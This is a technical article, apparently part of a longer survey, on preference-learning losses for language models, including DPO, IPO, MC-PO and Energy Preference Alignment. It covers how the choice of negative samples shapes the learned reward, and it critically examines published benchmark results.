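$$\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y_k) \prod_{j \neq k} q(y_j)}{\sum_i \pi_{\text{chosen}}(y_i) \prod_{j \neq i} q(y_j)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y_k)/q(y_k)}{\sum_i \pi_{\text{chosen}}(y_i)/q(y_i)},$$

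where the prompt is implicit and the second form follows from dividing top and bottom by $\prod_j q(y_j)$. The cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax matches these probabilities for every set of candidates. That requires

$$h^*(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be any function of the prompt. The number of negatives has dropped out.

With Ma and Collins's correction in the score, $q$ appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is $r/\beta = \log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + c(x)$, which is exact imitation of the chosen responses. Preference training normally leaves the correction out and uses the reward as the score wherever the negatives came from. The optimum is then

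$$\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

and the energy-based policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, \pi_{\text{chosen}}/q$. It equals the chosen distribution only if the negatives come from the reference policy. Suppose two responses are equally common among the chosen ones, but the proposal generates one of them ten times as often as the other. The more frequent negative ends up with a reward $2.3\,\beta$ lower, although nobody has judged it to be worse.

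In self-play fine-tuning, the negatives are independent, and the previous model is both the proposal and the reference policy. An exact round at $\beta = 1$ therefore reproduces the demonstrations.

Chen and colleagues make the proposal part of their probability model, and they assume that the chosen responses are samples from $\pi^*$, the optimum of RLHF. Putting their undivided score into the formula for $h^*$ gives

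$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This is $\pi^*$ when $\beta = 1$ and the negatives come from the reference policy, but generally not otherwise.

### Pairs that a labeller compared

In a real preference pair, both responses exist before either is labeled. Whether a response is rejected depends on the response it is compared with, so the derivation for independent negatives doesn't apply.

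Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, cover both cases. They start from $\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that $y$ is the chosen response, given that the pair consists of $y$ and $y'$. Apart from constants, the pairwise loss is the average over compared pairs of

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big( \omega(y \succ y' \mid x) \,\Big\|\, \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big) \Big),$$

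where each probability stands for a biased coin. The proposal affects only the weights in this average, because it determines how often each pair comes up. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, their underlying reward makes every term zero at once, and the weights no longer matter. The loss then recovers the Bradley-Terry reward whatever the proposal was.

The comparisons have to connect all the responses. Comparing A with B and B with C determines the difference in reward between A and C, but if C never appears in a comparison, its reward could be anything.

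Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the chosen and rejected responses are independent, $\omega$ has the Bradley-Terry form, with reward $\log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{rejected}})$. So a Bradley-Terry model can fit a dataset perfectly even if nobody compared the two responses in any pair. They suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, for example when someone produced the chosen response by editing the rejected one. But dependence alone doesn't show that the model is wrong. If the two responses in a pair must differ, they are dependent, because knowing one rules it out as the other, and the Bradley-Terry model can still hold exactly.

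If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold, the fitted rewards depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times in three. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, the fitted gap between them approaches $\ln 2$. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, Pukdee and colleagues found that the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 0.028 when Bradley-Terry held and 0.066 when it didn't. More data brought the rewards closer to the best Bradley-Terry fit in both cases, but even the best fit can't reproduce preferences that violate the model.

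With limited data, the choice of comparisons affects how accurate the learned reward is, even under the Bradley-Terry model. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues varied the negatives from very low-scoring to very high-scoring responses, adjusting the distribution of chosen responses each time to keep the correct reward the same. Accuracy was poor at both extremes because some reward differences were almost untested. The researchers use the term "connectivity" for how well the compared pairs reveal differences between candidate rewards that would matter on the test pairs.

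They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2% accuracy, and SHP gave 78.4%. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, gave 74.0% and 74.8% and had much lower connectivity to the test data. Although SHP had the highest connectivity, UltraFeedback gave higher accuracy because the model trained on it separated responses by wider reward margins.

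### Three sources of negatives in one example

The example with responses A, B and C shows how much the source of the negatives can matter. The figures below follow from the formulas above and do not come from a published experiment. The reference policy is uniform, $\beta = 1$, and the true rewards are $\ln 4$, $\ln 2$ and 0. This time every pair consists of two different responses, and the three possible pairs are equally common. A beats B two times in three and C four times in five, so its share of the chosen responses is

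$$\frac{1}{3}\left( \frac{2}{3} + \frac{4}{5} \right) = \frac{22}{45}.$$

The chosen distribution over A, B and C is 22/45, 15/45, 8/45. The rejected distribution is the reverse, 8/45, 15/45, 22/45. With unlimited data, minimising the pairwise loss gives these policies:

| Source of the negative | A | B | C | Implied chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same comparison as the chosen response | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 80% |
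| Independent draw from the reference policy | 0.489 | 0.333 | 0.178 | 73% |
| Independent draw from the rejected distribution | 0.669 | 0.243 | 0.088 | 88% |

Every row uses the same loss and the same chosen responses. Real pairs recover the original rewards, and independent reference negatives reproduce the chosen distribution. Independent rejected negatives move the policy further towards A than either of the other two.

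A developer could turn real pairs into independent rejected negatives by shuffling the rejected responses among the pairs for the prompt. In the original data, a single judgement makes A chosen and C rejected, and the odds in favour of A are 4 to 1. After shuffling, the two labels come from separate judgements. A outnumbers C by 22 to 8 among the chosen responses, and C outnumbers A by the same ratio among the rejected ones. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 7.6 to 1. A reference negative is as likely to be A as C, so the odds are just the first ratio, 2.75 to 1.

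The difference between learning from real comparisons and imitation is clearer if we change the mix of pairs. Suppose 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, and the other two pairs make up 10% each. C then accounts for only 5% of the chosen responses, mainly because it is rarely compared. Training with negatives sampled independently from the reference model would teach the policy to produce C 5% of the time. Training on the real pairs still gives C a probability of 0.143, because it wins as often against each of the other responses as before.

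Pukdee and colleagues prove that drawing chosen and negative responses independently can reproduce any Bradley-Terry preferences if both distributions are suitable. Here, drawing chosen responses from the energy-based policy (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) and negatives from the uniform reference policy would give the same $\omega$ as the real pairs. Chen and colleagues assume this sampling scheme. The actual chosen responses have a different distribution, but minimizing the pairwise loss still gives $\pi^*$, because the loss depends on which response wins each comparison.

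### What more negatives can improve

Using more negatives reduces the error from fitting the model to a finite sample. Ma and Collins prove that, when the number of negatives $M$ is large enough, the gap in long-run mean squared error between this method and maximum likelihood is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{M}$. They also trained small language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with the next word as the response. The smallest model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 113.8 with 200 negatives per word to 110.6 with 1,600, compared with 111.5 for maximum likelihood.

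Using more negatives helps most when the chosen distribution and the proposal differ a lot. Suppose half the chosen responses cite a source, but only one reference response in a thousand does, and the negatives are independent draws from the reference policy. The correct gap in $r/\beta$ between responses with and without a citation is about 6.9. Pairs in which only the chosen response has a citation favour a larger gap. Pairs in which only the negative has one favour a smaller gap, but they occur just once in 2,000 pairs. A dataset of 1,000 pairs has a 61% chance of containing none of them, in which case the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes. With 100 negatives per chosen response, about one set in 21 has a chosen response without a citation and at least one negative with one.

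Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with one, two and three randomly selected negatives per prompt. Its average win rate against GPT-4 barely changed on two tests of open-ended instruction following. It was 33.7%, 33.7% and 34.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and 60.3%, 61.5% and 61.2% on Arena-Hard. The standard deviation across training runs changed more, falling from 2.5 to 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 when they added a second negative, but they ran each setting only three times. They took the top-ranked response as the chosen one and the negatives from the same ranked list, so the negatives were not strictly independent draws.

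More negatives cannot correct for the wrong proposal, because the optimum does not depend on the number of negatives, $M$. In the three-response example, unlimited negatives from the rejected distribution would still give A a probability of 0.669.

A separate limit applies when researchers use the loss to measure how different two distributions are. In representation learning the same loss is called InfoNCE, and the measurement is

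$$\log(M + 1) - \mathcal{L}_M = \log \frac{\exp h(x, y_0)}{\frac{1}{M+1} \sum_{i=0}^{M} \exp h(x, y_i)}.$$

This estimates the log ratio of the chosen distribution to the proposal at $y_0$. The estimate can't exceed $\log(M + 1)$, because the softmax probability of the true response can't exceed 1. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) shows that this ceiling holds for any scoring function. The ceiling is 0.69 with one negative and 4.6 with 100. In the citation example, the true log ratio for a response with a citation is 6.2, so the estimate would need about 500 negatives to reach it.

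The ceiling applies only to the estimate; the difference between two fitted scores can be as large as needed to fit the data. The estimate's average over the data also cannot exceed $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}} \,\|\, q)$. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that this average can be well below the divergence even when the ceiling is above it. In the three-response example with independent reference negatives, the divergence is 0.075. A single negative gives an average estimate of 0.038, although the fitted scores are exactly right and the ceiling is 0.69. We cannot calculate the divergence directly from the scores because they contain the unknown offset $c(x)$.

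Methods without this ceiling also have drawbacks. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) reports that training with one such objective could be unstable because of an exponential in its bound on the log partition function. According to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), InfoNCE is popular partly because its estimates vary less than those of some competitors.

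### Pairs that one side always wins

In the citation example, the reward gap could grow without limit because the data happened to contain no counterexample. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gap grows this way whenever one response always beats another.

Let $\Delta = r(x, y) - r(x, y')$ be the reward gap, and suppose $y$ wins every comparison. The loss, $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, has slope $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is negative at every finite $\Delta$, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, if only slightly. The loss is 0.0067 at $\Delta = 5$ and 0.000045 at $\Delta = 10$. Under the energy-based policy, the odds of $y'$ against $y$ are proportional to $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$. For any fixed $\beta$, these odds go to zero as $\Delta$ grows, so a stronger KL penalty no longer keeps the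 policy near the reference policy.

This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of them prefer $y$, three independent labels all favour $y$ about half the time, and a single label is always one-sided. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model offers some protection, because developers regularise it and it tends to underfit such data. DPO has no separate reward model. They tested it on three responses with one label per pair, where $a$ beat both $b$ and $c$, and $b$ beat $c$. DPO put all its probability on $a$ at every $\beta$ they tried. Stopping training early can reduce this effect.

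Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with a response's average win rate against responses from a fixed sampler $\mu$. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\left( \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\Pr(y \text{ beats } y')\big] \right).$$

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the exponential can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) identifies this bound as the reason IPO avoids the over-optimisation seen with DPO, whose unbounded reward can outweigh the KL penalty.

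IPO can also train directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. For one pair, the loss is

$$\left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2.$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred response's log ratio rises above the rejected one's, whereas IPO's loss rises again once the difference passes $1/(2\beta)$. If there are only two responses, the reference policy is uniform and one response is always preferred, DPO gives that response a probability of 100% for any $\beta$. IPO gives it a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 51% at $\beta = 10$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

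When preferences are less one-sided, the two methods can differ mainly in scale. In the three-response example, the win rates against a uniform sampler are 0.656, 0.500 and 0.344, counting a response as winning half the time against itself. IPO at $\beta = 1$ gives A a probability of only 0.386. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.22 gives the three responses probabilities of 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, the same policy as the Bradley-Terry reward at $\beta = 1$.

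In the formula from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the reward also depends on the sampler $\mu$. If $\mu$ produces C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the gap between A's and B's win rates falls from 0.156 to 0.140. The change is small, but a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to real pairs wouldn't change at all.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, because IPO's margin is fixed, it can reach zero loss with the pair still in the wrong order when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 5, which corrects the order only if the reference policy makes the rejected response less than about 148 times as likely as the chosen one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) states that IPO, like DPO,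 controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Both responses could become a thousand times less likely than under the reference policy without changing the loss.

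## Choosing which negatives to sample

The reward learned with a pairwise loss depends on where the negatives come from, so a developer with several rejected responses to a prompt must choose which to train on. Two groups derive an answer from the partition function, and their recommendations appear to conflict. Chen and colleagues train against hard negatives, which are rejected responses that the policy currently scores highly. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds weak negatives, which are responses to different prompts.

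### Contrastive divergence

The exact likelihood gradient requires samples from the model, which Markov chain Monte Carlo can supply. The method starts from an outcome and moves at random, favouring outcomes that the model makes likely, until its position follows the model's distribution. Running such a chain to the end at every training step usually takes too much computation. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002, starts the chain at a training example and stops it after a few steps, often only one. If the model already matches the data, a training example is a typical sample from the model, and these steps change nothing on average. Otherwise the chain drifts towards outcomes to which the model gives too much probability, and training lowers their scores.

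Chen and colleagues apply this idea to preference data in a method called MC-PO. The score is still $h = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the model they fit is proportional to $q\, e^{h}$, with $q$ again the proposal distribution. One step of the chain works as follows:

1. Start from the chosen response $y_0$.
2. Draw $L$ other responses from $q$.
3. Give each candidate, including $y_0$, the weight $w_i = e^{h_i} / \sum_j e^{h_j}$.
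4. Draw one candidate with these weights and use it as the rejected response.

MC-PO takes a single step per update. It uses responses already in the dataset in place of draws from $q$, so training generates no new text and only recomputes the weights as the policy changes. If step 4 returned the chosen response $y_0$, the pair would be two identical responses and have no gradient. The experiments seem to leave $y_0$ out of the draw, since Chen and colleagues call the three selection rules they compare equivalent when a prompt has a single negative, which would be false if $y_0$ were also a candidate.

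Here is the draw for four rejected responses with made-up log ratios:

| Response | $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Score at $\beta = 0.01$ | Chance at $\beta = 0.01$ | Chance at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 37% | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 31% | 12% |
| 3 | −40 | −0.4 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 4 | −100 | −1.0 | 11% | 0.0005% |

The experiments use $\beta = 0.01$, which makes the draw fairly even. Response 4 is $e^{100}$ times less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy, but it is still drawn one time in nine. At the start of training every log ratio is zero, so the draw is uniform and MC-PO is the same as DPO with a random rejected response. MC-PO begins to favour hard negatives only as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

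Chen and colleagues describe a hard negative as one that closely resembles the chosen response. The weights instead measure how much more probable a response has become relative to the reference policy, so a response can have a high weight without resembling the chosen one.

Their second argument for hard negatives is that these produce larger updates. The gradient of the pairwise loss contains the factor $\sigma(h_1 - h_0)$, where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Dai and Du describe this factor as weighting each pair by how badly the current policy ranks it. If the chosen response in the example has a score of 0.5, the factor is 0.43 for response 1 and 0.18 for response 4, so a step against response 1 moves the policy further.

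### How MC-PO performed

Chen and colleagues started from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from various language models. The top response was the chosen one. They dropped the second to reduce noise, which left five candidates, and the DPO baseline picked one of these at random. They tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, so every reported figure took 21 training runs. Mistral-Large judged the results against GPT-4's responses. The table gives win rates in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds in parentheses:

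| Model and benchmark | DPO | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.74 (2.51) | 35.84 (0.31) |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 60.25 (2.12) | 63.77 (0.81) |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | 25.07 (6.81) | 30.86 (0.91) |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 42.01 (11.88) | 52.75 (2.00) |

MC-PO is ahead of DPO in all four rows, but DPO varied so much between seeds that only MC-PO's lead with Llama on Arena-Hard exceeds two standard errors. MC-PO's results also varied less between seeds in every row, which is a more consistent difference than its lead.

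A control experiment gives better evidence that the selection matters. Chen and colleagues paired each chosen response with all of its rejected responses and ran DPO on the enlarged dataset, treating the negatives alike. Training took four times as long, and Llama reached 34.18% on AlpacaEval 2 and 59.62% on Arena-Hard, below MC-PO on both. MC-PO itself adds about 30% to DPO's training time, and a chain of several steps would add more.

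They also tried always taking the highest-weight candidate and always taking the lowest-weight one. With five good candidates, the highest-weight rule did about as well as the random draw. The lowest-weight rule gave worse and less stable results. When they removed highly ranked responses from the pool, both MC-PO and the highest-weight rule performed worse, so the method depends on having good rejected responses to choose from.

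This may explain a weaker result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through extensive instruction tuning. The model wrote all six candidates for each prompt, and they were very similar. MC-PO beat DPO by 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 0.8 on Arena-Hard, but another preference loss, CPO, beat both on Arena-Hard.

With a varied pool, MC-PO also benefits from using several negatives. Increasing the number from one to three raised Llama's win rate from 35.84% to 37.40% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 63.77% to 66.16% on Arena-Hard. Adding random negatives had raised the win rate by less than a point on either benchmark.

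In another test, Chen and colleagues added a corrupted copy of the chosen response, with two tokens swapped, to each pool. After DPO with only these copies as rejected responses, the model won 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 3% on Arena-Hard. When two responses are almost identical, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. With rejected responses picked at random from the whole pool, DPO scored about ten points lower on each benchmark than with the clean data, while MC-PO scored about seven points lower on AlpacaEval 2 and six on Arena-Hard.

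The paper's explanation is that MC-PO favors semantically hard negatives over near-copies of the chosen response, but the sampling weights don't obviously produce that preference. A near-copy shares almost all its tokens with the chosen response, so training on the chosen response should also raise the copy's log ratio and make MC-PO more likely to sample it. Counting how often MC-PO picked the corrupted copies would settle this.

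### Counting hard negatives twice

The likelihood gradient needs an equally weighted average over samples from the model. MC-PO draws approximately such samples, but its logistic loss then weights them again by $\sigma(h_1 - h_0)$. In the example with four candidates and a chosen score of 0.5, a softmax loss over all five responses would give response 1 a weight 3.3 times that of response 4. MC-PO draws response 1 more often than response 4 by the same factor of 3.3 and then gives it 2.3 times the weight, so the overall ratio becomes 7.7.

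The effect on the learned reward follows from the formula for independent negatives, although Chen and colleagues do not derive it. They assume that the chosen responses come from the optimal policy $\pi^*$. If the negatives come from any fixed distribution $n$, the pairwise loss is lowest at $h = \log(\pi^*/n) + c(x)$. With a large pool of candidates, MC-PO draws from $n \propto q\, e^{h}$, a distribution that changes with the scores. Each update treats the current draw as fixed, so training can only settle where both equations hold:

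$$h = \log \frac{\pi^*}{q} - h + c'(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi^*}{q} + c''(x).$$

Up to a constant for each prompt, the scores and the policy's log ratios are half what random negatives from $q$ would give. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a uniform reference policy and proposal, $\beta = 1$, and chosen responses from $\pi^* = (4/7, 2/7, 1/7)$, random negatives recover $\pi^*$. Negatives from the model give probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, so A is only twice as likely as C, rather than four times as likely.

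With one candidate, there is nothing to select, so the reward is not halved. With a pool of five, the reduction should fall between none and half. Real comparisons do not remove the problem either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the way pairs are sampled does no harm if a labeller judges each pair after it is selected. In MC-PO, however, the ranking comes first, and the policy is then used to choose among the losers. For long lists whose rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, this again halves the reward.

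We can count each sample once in two ways. The first is true contrastive divergence, which raises $h(y_0)$ and lowers $h(y_1)$ by equal amounts, without the logistic factor. The second is to keep the logistic loss and subtract from each score a frozen copy of $\log(n/q)$ at that response. The two corrected scores in a pair then start out equal, so every pair gets a weight of 1/2 and the average gradient is half the likelihood gradient. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (2023) extends Ma and Collins's proof that the ranking loss with this kind of correction has the right optimum.

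This flaw probably has little effect on the benchmark results. At $\beta = 0.01$, the exact optimum with random negatives multiplies the reference policy by $(\pi^*/q)^{100}$, and halving the log ratio reduces the exponent to 50. Two epochs of training are unlikely to bring the policy close to either optimum, so MC-PO's gains more plausibly come from the path training takes than from the optimum it would eventually reach.

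### When the model supplies its own positives

The online version, OnMC-PO, divides training into three equal parts. At the start of each part, the current policy generates six responses to every prompt, and a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters picks the best one as the chosen response. The other five are the candidates for the negative.

To justify this, Chen and colleagues use their result that the estimated gradient of $\log Z$ is unbiased if $y_0$ comes from the model and the other samples come independently from the proposal. They think this explains why online methods do better than offline ones. But $\log Z$ is only one of the two terms in the loss. The full likelihood gradient is the difference between an average over the positives and the same average over the model's samples, so its expected value is zero when the positives are the model's own samples.

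The estimate is unbiased, but the true value is zero, so training a model on random samples of its own output as if they were good examples teaches it nothing on average.

The training signal has to come from choosing the best of the six responses. If the policy produces A, B and C equally often, a randomly chosen positive is A a third of the time, so the expected gradient for A's score is zero. If A has the highest reward and a judge always picks the highest-reward response, the best of six is A 91% of the time, and the exact gradient for A's score is 0.58. But a winner selected this way is no longer a sample from the model, so the unbiasedness result does not apply. MC-PO's sampling also breaks the assumption that the negatives are drawn independently from the proposal.

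The experiments separate the effect of fresh samples from that of hard negatives, at least for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.22 | 75.88 |
| MC-PO | 66.90 | 76.71 |
| Online DPO, random negatives | 72.63 | 73.28 |
| OnMC-PO | 72.63 | 77.71 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the two online methods tie, so fresh samples account for all of the improvement over the offline methods. On Arena-Hard, online DPO does worse than offline DPO, but selecting the negatives appears to make online training slightly better than offline DPO.

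### Preference data with more than one best fit

Hong and colleagues start from a different problem. The pairwise loss does not determine the reward of a response that never appears in a comparison, so many policies can minimise it equally well. Suppose labellers compare A with B, prefer A two times in three, and never see C. A policy that produces A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 fits these judgements perfectly, and so does one that produces C 99% of the time, A 0.67% and B 0.33%. Both make A twice as likely as B, which is all that the judgements determine.

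The construction works for any response outside the comparisons. If we raise its probability and multiply all the others by a common factor, the probability ratio within every compared pair stays the same. No dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so if the policy could be any distribution, the DPO loss would never have a unique minimiser in practice. According to Hong and colleagues, nobody knows a necessary and sufficient condition for a unique fit when there are infinitely many candidates.

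Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for Plackett-Luce rankings in *HPS*. When rewards are bounded, the loss curves upwards only in directions that the data cover. If a reward is a weighted sum of features and two responses to the same prompt never differ in one of them, changing that feature's weight doesn't change the loss.

A real network cannot change the probability of C without affecting other responses, because the same parameters determine all their probabilities. DPO also starts at the reference policy, where C has a sensible probability. So the argument proves that the data alone do not determine the optimum of RLHF, but it does not imply that DPO will end up far from that optimum. In a lay summary, Hong and colleagues accept that the Bradley-Terry model works adequately for training separate reward models and attribute the flaw to DPO. But the data leave a separate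 reward model's score for C just as unconstrained, and reinforcement learning would then train the policy on that score.

As evidence that DPO misses the right solution, they compared the labelled rejected response to a prompt with responses written for other prompts. A person would find these mismatched responses far worse, so their log-ratio rewards ought to be much lower. After DPO, the rewards were not substantially different. This may matter little for generation. If the reference policy gives a mismatched response a probability of $e^{-500}$, the model will not produce it whether its log ratio is 0 or −200.

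### One response that beats all others

The alternative from Hong and colleagues is to model the probability that people prefer $y$ to every other possible response. They assume that it has the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x, y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(r(x, y')\big)},$$

where the sum runs over all strings of any length, and call this the Infinite Preference Model. Unlike the partition function of the energy-based policy, the sum does not weight the strings by the reference policy. Training replaces $r$ with the log-ratio reward and maximises the likelihood of responses drawn from $p$.

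They prove that this likelihood has exactly one maximum, where the log-ratio reward equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt. The policy at this maximum is the optimum of RLHF. This holds because the forward KL from $p$ to the model is zero only when their rewards differ by a constant, which the policy's normalisation fixes.

Uniqueness comes from how the Infinite Preference Model treats missing responses. A string that never appears as the best response has probability zero, and the model must learn to give it none, as in ordinary imitation by maximum likelihood. The pairwise loss instead leaves the reward unknown for any string that labellers never see. The theorem also assumes that positives come from $p$, so people would have to pick the best of all possible strings. In the experiments, the positive is the best of four responses written by language models, so its distribution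 depends on how often those models write each response as well as on preference.

The infinite sum converges only under further assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that people could prefer only a finite set of responses above all others, and that every string outside this set has a reward of minus infinity, so the sum over the true rewards converges. They call the assumptions mild, and the set may be very large. But to match a reward of minus infinity, the policy would have to give those strings a probability of exactly zero. A network with finite logits cannot do this, so a real language model could only approach the optimum.

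At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every log-ratio reward is zero and every term in the model's own sum is 1. Over infinitely many strings this sum diverges, which leaves the probability model undefined.

A length limit makes the sum finite but still unmanageable. For the roughly $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens to contribute at most 1 to the sum in total, their scores would have to average about −1,082. At $\beta = 0.01$, that means a log ratio of about −108,000, or a drop in log-probability of more than 1,000 per token, which is a larger change than any ordinary training run makes to a policy.

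### From the infinite sum to mismatched responses

Hong and colleagues avoid computing the sum by using energy discrepancy, a method that Schröder and colleagues introduced for fitting energy-based models of discrete data. The method adds noise to a preferred response, draws $M$ candidate originals that could have produced the noisy version, and trains the model to score the real original above them. If the noise leaves enough uncertainty about the original, only the right model minimizes the energy discrepancy. If the noise also meets a symmetry condition, the error of the sampled loss approaches zero as the numbers of positives and negatives grow.

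Their practical loss, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), keeps the contrastive form but takes its negatives from elsewhere. For prompt $x$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EPA}} = -\log \frac{e^{h(x, y_w)}}{e^{h(x, y_w)} + \sum_{k} e^{h(x, y_{l,k})} + \sum_{j} e^{h(x, \tilde{y}_j)}},$$

where $h$ is again the log-ratio reward, the $y_{l,k}$ are the rejected responses to this prompt, and the $\tilde{y}_j$ are responses to other prompts in the same training batch. With one rejected response and no mismatched ones, this is the DPO loss.

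Neither kind of negative comes from a noise process that satisfies the conditions of the theorem. Hong and colleagues point out that the symmetry condition is sufficient but not necessary. They justify their choice on the grounds that rejected responses are informative because they are close in meaning to the chosen one, and that mismatched responses add variety. This heuristic is reasonable, but it does not extend the theorem's guarantee to EPA. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they claimed that EPA's approximation error almost surely vanishes with enough negatives. They removed this claim from the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, where they describe the loss as an adaptation of an existing objective.

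We can also ask what mismatched responses would teach on their own. They are independent of the chosen response, so the formula for independent negatives applies:

$$h^*(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{\bar{\pi}(y)} + c(x),$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the distribution of responses averaged over all prompts. This score measures how much better a response suits this prompt than others. A general reply that fits many prompts scores poorly even where it is correct. A fine-tuned model already answers the question in front of it, so mismatched responses alone should teach it little about quality.

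### What the EPA experiments found

The figures below come from the December 2024 preprint. Hong and colleagues took a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and trained it further on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt and labels from GPT-4. All methods used $\beta = 0.01$. AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, here adjusted for response length, and MT-Bench reports an average score out of 10.

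| Rejected responses | Mismatched responses | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 8.16 | 6.44 |
| 1 | 0 (DPO) | 17.43 | 7.55 |
| 0 | 2 | 9.37 | 6.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 21.14 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.20 | 7.71 |
| 1 | 6 | 16.63 | 7.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 17.30 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 22.03 | 7.58 |
| 3 | 8 | 24.54 | 7.19 |
| 3 | 10 | 23.58 | 7.43 |

Training with mismatched responses alone barely improves on the starting model, as the formula suggests. Adding two more rejected responses without any mismatched ones does not help either. Combining rejected and mismatched responses usually helps, and the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2 over the corresponding loss without mismatched responses is about seven points.

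The pattern fits the theory less well. If mismatched responses worked by improving an estimate of the infinite sum, adding more of them should improve results. With one rejected response, increasing the number of mismatched responses from one to six lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.14% to 16.63%, below DPO's. With three rejected responses, the setting with the highest win rate had the lowest MT-Bench score.

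The comparison also has weaknesses. For each method, Hong and colleagues saved a model after each of three epochs and kept the one with the best MT-Bench score, which is also one of the two results they report. They don't report how much the results vary across seeds, and their standard setting's 1.8-point lead over DPO is small compared with the variation Chen and colleagues saw in DPO.

Adding a constant margin to the rejected response's score in the loss gives DPO most of the same gain. It raised DPO to 22.33% on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of plain EPA, and to 7.67 on MT-Bench, nearly equal to plain EPA. EPA with a margin reached 23.00% and 7.68. Hong and colleagues interpret the margin as a rough substitute for more negatives, since adding 1.4 to a response's score is like counting that response about four times. But using three real rejected responses and no mismatched ones did no better than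 using one, so extra negatives alone don't seem to explain why the margin helps.

In the training curves, DPO's MT-Bench score fell quickly after the first epoch, while EPA's peaked at the end of the second and then declined more slowly. Hong and colleagues trained both methods at values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 and measured how much reward each gained for a given divergence from the reference policy. EPA generally gained more reward when the divergence was large, and the two were indistinguishable when it was small. Both results are consistent with their description of the mismatched responses as a regulariser, which keeps the policy from making bad responses more likely as a side effect. They acknowledge that EPA needs more computation and memory than DPO.

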